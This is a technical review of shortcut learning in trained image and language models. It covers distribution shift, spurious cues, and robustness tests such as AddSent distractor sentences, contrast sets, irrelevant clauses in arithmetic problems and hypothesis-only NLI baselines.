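# Why Trained Language and Image Models Fail Outside Their Training Distribution: The Evidence for Shortcut Features

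## Background: training, distribution shift and shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on its training data and on similar test data, but is not the rule its developers intended. The model then fails when the data change. A common example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, and then get a cow on a beach wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but real networks make similar mistakes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites networks that misclassify cows away from grassland, and a network that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

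Much of the research concerns image classifiers and language models that developers have trained further on one labelled task. Models of both kinds have scored higher than humans on standard tests. These tests typically draw their examples from the same distribution as the training data, which makes shortcuts very hard to notice.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Supervised learning starts from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph with the word "cow". The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turns an input x into a predicted label. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true label y, and training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make the average loss L(θ) over the n training examples as small as possible:

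$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula does not include the reason an input has its label, so a model fitted this way may use any correlation that lowers the loss, whatever its origin. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states that such a model exploits all the correlations in its training data. That is probably too strong, because with the most common loss function for classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

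A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will do well on new examples, because a large network can memorise its training data. Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training and score the model on that held-out test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this score estimates the error the model would make on an endless stream of further examples from the same distribution. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the estimate is only about 0.3 percentage points. The score does not guarantee similar performance on examples from a different distribution.

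Researchers usually make the training and test sets alike by splitting the data at random. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this step, pointing out that data aren't naturally shuffled. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, a popular dataset derived from it, mixes the writers evenly between training and test sets, which discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

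### Two language tasks and one image task

Most language models in this research are trained in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe both stages in *BERT*, which introduced the Google model of that name, later a standard subject of shortcut studies. In pretraining, they took 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals. This stage needs no labelled data. In fine-tuning, they added one output layer and kept training all the parameters on labelled examples of a single task. Fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, so researchers can repeat it many times under controlled conditions.

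In natural language inference (NLI), a common task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 such pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed photo captions, which served as premises, to about 2,500 paid online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker might write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). No caption appeared in both the training and test sets, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets in the same way, so a habit common among them would show up in both. BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on MNLI,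 a later NLI dataset.

In extractive question answering the model marks the span of a given paragraph that answers a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, gathered 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles; one asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer in the paragraph is "gravity". They score a prediction by its F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

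$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. If the reference is "gravity", a model that marks "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. The score excludes articles and punctuation, uses the best match among several reference answers, and is averaged over questions. People scored 86.8 in the original study. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses a higher human score, 91.22, and reports that a model first passed it in September 2018. BERT scored 93.2 a month later.

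The standard benchmark for image models was the annual ImageNet contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its classification data had 1,000 categories, with 1.3 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose true category is not among the model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification track.

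### Shift, cues and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference in statistics between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) expresses this as a change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Data from the training source are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). No model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, but the interesting shifts are ones that people handle with little difficulty.

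Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of each label given the full input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the inputs typical of each label do not. A move from pastures to beaches looks like covariate shift, because the correct label for a cow on sand is still "cow". But if a model uses only the background, the relation it depends on has changed, and a green background indicates a cow less often than before.

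Much of the literature uses the word "features" for two things that are useful to separate. A cue is a property of the input that helps predict the label, such as a word, a texture or a shape. A feature is a quantity that the trained network computes internally. The intended cue is the property that defines the task for people, such as the meaning of a sentence or the object in a photograph.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, but it can still be dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other fairly well. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers they first coded used a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant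 to the task, failed to generalise, was not what a person would use, or did social harm. For the study of shortcuts, the useful definition of a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not across the task as people understand it.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on links between features and labels that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that "perform well on i.i.d. test data" (independent and identically distributed, meaning held-out data from the training source) but fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, where the data differ systematically from the training data. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that fit the training data. Overfitted rules memorise training examples and fail on held-out ones, so an ordinary test set catches them.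 The intended solution passes both the held-out and the OOD tests.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this dataset: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When they moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other rules.

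The same ambiguity occurs in real text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer. Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But the runs differed widely on pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, so that a doctor's visit to a lawyer becomes a lawyer's visit to a doctor. The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis in such pairs, and the share that a run labelled correctly varied from 0% to 66%.

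The definition depends on a human judgement about which solution is intended, as Geirhos and colleagues admit. More formal definitions exist, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not settled on one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the spurious part of the input as the part that, during training, carries information about the target beyond what the core part carries, but carries none in deployment. This covers cases where the link between the spurious part and the target disappears. It fits less well when the link reverses, because a reversed cue is still informative to anyone who knows about the reversal.

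### A numerical example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and every input contains two cues. The spurious cue matches the label in 90% of training examples. A person could always tell the label from the intended cue, but the network reads that cue imperfectly, and its reading matches the label in 80% of examples, both in training and on new data.

| Rule | Link as in training | Link broken | Link reversed |
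|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious cue only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Follow the intended cue only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best in-distribution predictor | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The calculation for the last row assumes that the cues are independent given the label, meaning that among examples with the same label, whether one cue matches doesn't affect the chance that the other does. Their log-odds can then be added. The spurious cue contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20, towards the label it indicates, and the intended cue contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. When the cues agree, the odds are 36 to 1 that they are right. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the spurious cue, a probability of about 69%, so the best in-distribution predictor follows the spurious cue. The cues disagree in 26% of the training data, and the spurious cue is right in 18% of the data and wrong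 in the other 8%.

So a predictor that uses both cues gives exactly the same labels as a rule that ignores the intended cue, and differs only in its confidence. Nothing has gone wrong in the fitting. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that, with enough data and no further assumptions, no method beats empirical risk minimization (ERM) in-distribution, and that ERM was only ever meant for in-distribution prediction.

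In a close counterpart of this example, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit matched the label only 75% of the time, and then coloured the images red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, while a rule based on colour alone would score about 85% and 10%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% possible from the digit alone, so the digits could be learned when colour was removed.

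This kind of arithmetic explains only part of shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines bias as reliance on a shortcut beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier. It finds that networks do show this bias and can rely more on the less predictive of two cues when that cue is easier to extract.

### Three claims to keep apart

The most modest claim is that a model fails under a distribution shift. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, by Du, He and colleagues, reports that a BERT model's accuracy fell by more than 20% on out-of-distribution test sets for three language tasks. Such a drop may have several causes, such as harder questions or less reliable labels, which would also lower the accuracy of a model that had learned the intended rule.

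To show that a model fails because it relies on a shortcut, researchers also need evidence that its predictions depend on the cue, since finding the cue in the dataset is not enough. For instance, they can change only the cue and check whether the predictions change. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) first uses a language model to propose superficial patterns in the training texts, then separately tests whether the classifier uses them by editing the texts.

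The strongest claim is that the network's internal representation lacks the intended information, such as the shape of a cow in a picture. A network can rely on a shortcut without this being true. In the numerical example, the best predictor had both cues available and still gave the shortcut's labels. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) therefore measures the encoding of the spurious feature separately from the forgetting of the core one. The difference matters in practice because, if the representation does contain the intended information, retraining the last layer may be enough to make the network use it.

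Newly collected test sets, field reports and tests on new combinations of familiar parts mainly show whether a model fails under shift. Evidence that a model relies on a shortcut comes from edited inputs (such as reading-comprehension paragraphs with a distracting sentence added), from test sets on which a suspected rule gives wrong answers, and from images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, which ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. Training experiments also provide such evidence, because the experimenter controls how well each cue predicts the label. If a model does well when given only part of each input, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model given the whole input may not use it. Direct evidence on whether a network lacks information comes from inside the network, chiefly from small classifiers that researchers train on its internal activations.

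## Reading tests with altered text

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a cue by altering an existing test set. They edit the text of examples with known answers so that the correct answer either stays the same or changes in a known way, then compare the model's scores before and after. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this to SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph.

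### Adding a misleading sentence

SQuAD questions often repeat words from the sentence that contains the answer. A model can therefore do well by finding the part of the paragraph that shares the most words with the question and choosing a phrase of the right type there, such as a year for a question that begins with "when". Jia and Liang designed a procedure called AddSent to write sentences that make this rule give a wrong answer. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows.

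1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with others that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list that covers 26 types. For this question the list gives "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
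4. Five online workers each correct the statement, because the rules can produce broken English. Three more workers throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving sentence at random, so it requires no access to the model and every model gets the same text. AddAny does not require grammatical sentences. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly swaps them for other common words or words from the question, keeping the swaps that most reduce the model's expected F1. The result is gibberish that contains many of the question's words.

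On 1,000 SQuAD examples, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of these models while developing the method. Averaging the scores they reported for all sixteen gives 46.6 under AddOneSent. They ran AddAny only on the four development models, whose average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

The AddAny figure is the most dramatic but probably the least informative, because the attack seems to depend on quirks of a single network. Gibberish tuned to one version of a network called BiDAF cut that version's score to 2.7, while the other three models scored between 25.0 and 51.1 on the same text. AddSent sentences carried over much better. All four models scored between 27 and 41 whichever one the sentences were tuned to, so the networks seem to share the weakness that AddSent exploits.

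An edit like this is a fair test only if people can still answer the question. Jia and Liang gave the original and altered paragraphs to online workers and took a majority vote of three. Human F1 fell 3.4 points on AddOneSent, from 92.6 to 89.2, while the models lost almost 29 points. People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but that number is misleading because AddSent reports the worst result over up to five versions of a question, which gives people up to five chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had misled BiDAF and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question.

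The models' errors are better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in score. When one of the four models answered correctly on the original paragraph but incorrectly on the altered one, its wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The figure for people was 27.3%, so most human errors were unrelated to the added sentence.

The questions that a model still answered correctly also fit the word-matching explanation. Among those BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared an exact sequence of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model was also more likely to stay correct on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which in a short question can remove most of the overlap with the added sentence. When the overlap stayed high, the model could go wrong even if the added sentence was useless as an answer.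 To the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" AddSent added "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

### Overstability and oversensitivity

Adversarial examples were already well known in image classification, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can change the predicted label. Jia and Liang call this weakness oversensitivity, because the output changes even though the meaning stays the same. Their own examples show the reverse, which they call overstability. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" describe different events, but the models they tested treated the two sentences as equivalent. One would expect a shortcut to produce overstability, because a rule that uses only part of the input can't respond to changes in the rest.

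One model can have both weaknesses, and training against one can worsen the other. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) tested BERT on SQuAD examples with edits that changed the meaning, as in AddSent, and with edits that only replaced words with synonyms. After ordinary training, BERT scored 82.7 F1 on unedited examples, 48.8 on those with meaning-changing edits and 73.1 on those with synonym replacements.

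Zhou and colleagues then trained BERT on meaning-changing edits alone. Its score rose to 77.8 on those edits but fell to 26.4 on synonyms. Part of the drop may have occurred because the training edits included questions with no answer in the paragraph; they note that most of their models learned to fall back on "unanswerable". When they trained BERT on both kinds of edit together, it improved on both (84.1 and 76.5) but lost 3.7 points on unedited text.

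### Retraining on the altered paragraphs

A possible remedy for a model that fails on added sentences is to include such sentences in its training data. Jia and Liang generated one for every SQuAD training example, leaving out the workers' corrections to save money, and retrained BiDAF from scratch. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary SQuAD fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

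Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a new set of fake answers. When the answer was a person, for example, the fake one was now "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model that had never seen an added sentence. They conclude that the retrained model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. It had replaced one shortcut with another, which worked only because their program added sentences in such a regular way.

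Training on more varied misleading sentences helps, but only partly. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model whose SQuAD score halved when a single misleading sentence followed the paragraph. After fine-tuning on paragraphs with four or five such sentences, it did well on all the altered test sets except "prepend-1", in which the misleading sentence evidently came before the paragraph. The sentence's position was also one of the two details that had caused the retrained BiDAF to fail.

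Larger pretrained models have raised scores on the original test more than patching has. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) gives F1 scores of 65.7 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddOneSent for the smaller version of BERT. A large version of DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, scored 86.5 and 89.1. Neither baseline was specially trained to handle added sentences. DeBERTa's AddOneSent score is almost the same as the human score on that test in 2017.

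Small models still do clearly worse on altered text. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter version of ELECTRA on ordinary SQuAD. The model gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of the ordinary questions and 68.9% of the AddSent ones.

### Contrast sets and shuffled words

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit examples by hand, making small changes that usually change the correct answer. An expert might alter a few phrases in a film review to turn praise into criticism while keeping its subject and style. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model that relies on a cue the expert left unchanged will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

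Gardner et al. (2020) built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, working with the researchers who knew each dataset best. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of a test example, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by about 25 points in the worst case. On film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy dropped from about 94% to 84%, while human accuracy stayed near 94%. The paper also reports consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. This measure is stricter than average accuracy because giving the same answer to a whole group with different correct answers counts as a failure.

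Contrast sets improve on AddSent because the edited text is still an ordinary review or paragraph, with nothing irrelevant in it. However, one edit may change several cues at once. A low score shows that the model doesn't reliably follow the intended cue, but it often doesn't show which other cue the model follows.

Shuffling the words of a sentence removes information about word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) shuffled the inputs of BERT-based classifiers trained on several tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Between 75% and 90% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that 98.7% of examples in MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, had at least one shuffled version that still received the correct label. The first result is stronger evidence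 because it concerns predictions that stay the same under a random shuffle. The second study tried many shuffles of each example, and a model guessing among three labels would nearly always be right at least once.

Confusion over strange text is an unlikely explanation for these results, since the models performed much as they had on the original text. But the results don't show that the models never use word order. In many examples the words alone give away the answer: a review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative in any order. The results of the shuffling studies therefore depend as much on the tests as on the models. To find out whether a model uses word order when the answer depends on it, researchers need pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, like those in much of the HANS test set.

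### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Large language models can attempt a task from instructions and a few worked examples, without fine-tuning. Several groups have tested whether added text also misleads these models, mostly using GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school arithmetic word problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, the extra sentence might say how far Jeanne's neighbour travels to the bus station.

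Shi and colleagues wrote the sentences from templates so they could vary the topic, the overlap in names and the size of the numbers separately. This gave 58,052 altered problems, of which they used 4,000. They showed OpenAI's code-davinci-002 one solved example and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy was 95.0% on the original problems and 72.4% on the altered ones. It solved every tested variant for only 6 of the 100 original problems. The 95.0% is slightly inflated because the researchers had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so any rewording might have lowered the score a little.

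The sentences lowered accuracy more when they resembled the problem. Accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences and 63.1% with on-topic ones. Reusing names from the problem also lowered accuracy, while the size of the numbers had less effect.

Simple measures recovered some of the loss. Adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt raised accuracy to 77.8%. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 attempts was right, so the model could solve nearly all the altered problems but didn't do so reliably.

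Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a subtler kind of added text, which they call NoOp, for "no operation". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

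GSM-Symbolic turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, first without an irrelevant clause and then with one. The versions without the clause are a control, showing how much a model's score drops from the new names and numbers alone. All scores are percentages from 2024.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
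|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy didn't drop with the new names and numbers, but it dropped 32 points with the irrelevant clause. The small models' accuracy dropped much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before the altered version. This made little difference to some models, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. Worked examples that contained irrelevant clauses didn't help the two models for which they report this result, although similar examples had helped in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

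Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems that contained only necessary information. The rule "use every number" works on such problems but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number, so it fits the definition of a shortcut well. They also conclude that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning. That doesn't follow from these scores, because a model that gets 77.4% of the altered problems right is ignoring the irrelevant clause most of the time.

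### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models handle the older distractors well. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the hardest problems from Shi and colleagues. These reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. All three remained highly accurate, and longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy.

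Gema and colleagues had to write new distractors to find a failure. They told a model that it had an apple and an orange, inserted probability statements or Python code, and asked how many fruits it had. Accuracy was close to perfect with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 scored about 70% on its shortest attempts and 30% on its longest. The models often reached the simple answer in their reasoning and then went back to the irrelevant material, apparently to use everything in the prompt. Distractors from remote subjects, such as philosophical remarks about the essence of an apple, reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points.

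Long documents cause larger losses. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, random chat histories or "hard negatives" to eleven existing tests. A language model wrote the hard negatives to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 on the clean tests to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard negatives.

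Results on individual tests varied widely around the average. Hard negatives lowered the same model's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Some of that second drop may reflect unfair questions. Jia and Liang's workers checked that the added text didn't contradict the right answer, whereas the filter that Lee and colleagues describe removes distractors that would help with the answer. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports a smaller loss for an older model on a similar task. GPT-4's F1 fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when the researchers added four plausible fake paragraphs.

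Two studies of school mathematics in Bangla suggest that the problem is worse outside English, or at least lasted longer there. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of accuracy when a problem contained two irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points but wrote about five times as much text per problem.

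A test using news questions is closer to overstability in the original sense, because the edit changes the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes questions about real events with one false detail, such as the wrong person or date. Grok 4 scored 70.0% on these questions, and GPT-5 scored 19.0%, which is close to chance with six options. Leading systems scored over 90% on well-formed questions. An overly stable model would answer as if the false detail were true, but the scores don't show how often GPT-5 did this.

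Training against distractors has had mixed results here too. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran et al., 2025) found that irrelevant numbers lowered accuracy on word problems by about 26% in relative terms, and that fine-tuning on such problems improved it by only about 8%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had more success in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, using artificial problems in which they controlled every distractor. Training on strong distractors also improved performance on problems unlike those in the training set, a test that BiDAF failed in 2017.

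### A shortcut, or only unfamiliar text?

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still doubt that shortcuts explain them. SQuAD paragraphs don't normally end with a stray sentence about a different company, and networks can fail on unfamiliar text for many reasons. On this view, the edited tests are evidence only that models fail under a distribution shift.

There is something to this. Jia and Liang ran a version of AddAny that drew only on common words and left out the words of the question. The average score of the four models still fell from 75.7 to 46.1, so matching the question can't be the whole story. (The program did search for the most damaging words, which makes the loss larger than random words would cause.)

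The best way to separate the two explanations is to compare misleading additions with harmless ones of the same kind. In the arithmetic tests of Shi and colleagues, off-topic sentences lowered scores by about 14 points and on-topic sentences by about 32. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, random documents lowered scores by 7 points and hard negatives by almost 30. Roughly, the smaller drop in each pair is the effect of adding any text, and the difference between the two drops is the effect of the text resembling the question. Unfamiliarity therefore explains a meaningful share of the loss, but not most of it. Together with the finding that 96.6% of errors fell inside the added sentence, this is good evidence that the models in these tests rely on surface similarity.

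Another objection is that writers normally include a sentence because it matters, so a reader who looks for a use for every sentence is following a sensible convention. The human control for SQuAD largely answers this objection, because the people who read the AddOneSent paragraphs were used to the same convention and lost only 3.4 points.

The objection is stronger for arithmetic, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report human scores on the same problems. Shi and colleagues do cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults worse at solving problems. Some of the NoOp clauses are also arguably ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might wonder why the question mentions it. *Revisiting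 GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest, tries to reduce this risk by having two language models label each added clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant before the clause enters the test.

A model that fails on these edited texts may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that their model did, since adding one instruction or taking a vote over repeated attempts recovered much of the lost accuracy.

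## Tests that remove part of the input

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by deleting part of the input that a person would need. In natural language inference, the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. If a model can predict the label without the premise, the hypotheses must contain some other clue.

In this test, called a partial-input baseline, researchers remove the same part from every training and test example, train a model from scratch on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. (For photographs, the counterpart is a network that receives only small patches of the image.) The result describes the dataset, and researchers needed several more years to find out whether models that receive the whole input use the same clues.

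### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran the test on SNLI, the caption-based collection by Bowman and colleagues, and on MNLI, whose premises come from several genres. They used fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

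To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label. This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The highest-scoring words suggest how the online workers went about writing hypotheses quickly.

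| Label | Words that indicate it | Likely writing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | Replace something specific with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise or describe something incompatible with it |

"Cat" probably indicates contradiction because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their sample hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors" and a purpose, "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts because they come from the way people wrote the examples rather than from the task.

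They then split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Pretrained models show a similar gap. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a split from phrases that strongly indicate one label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 98.9% where the phrases indicated the right label and 75.8% where they indicated the wrong one. In one hard example, the premise entails a hypothesis that describes "a gentleman with no chest hair", although "no" usually indicates contradiction.

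We would expect these gaps if the models relied on artifacts, but the gaps don't prove that they did. Mislabelled and unusual examples also tend to end up in the hard group, so even a model that ignored the artifacts would probably do somewhat worse there.

### Other datasets and other clues

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which workers had written hypotheses to fit a given label. The network gained nothing on MPE, a smaller dataset whose hypotheses were existing captions of similar photographs. This suggests that the clues in SNLI came from asking workers to write hypotheses for a given label, though MPE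 may also have been too small for the network to learn much.

Some of the clues lay in a sentence's grammar rather than in individual words. In the FN+ dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled "not entailed" and 50 that it had correctly labelled "entailed". Only 20% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 88% of the second.

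A model can succeed without the premise by using ordinary knowledge about the world rather than an artifact of the dataset. On a dataset called SPR, the network scored 86.6%, better than the best published result for models that read both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient or aware, and one can guess without any premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. That knowledge would hold in other datasets as well.

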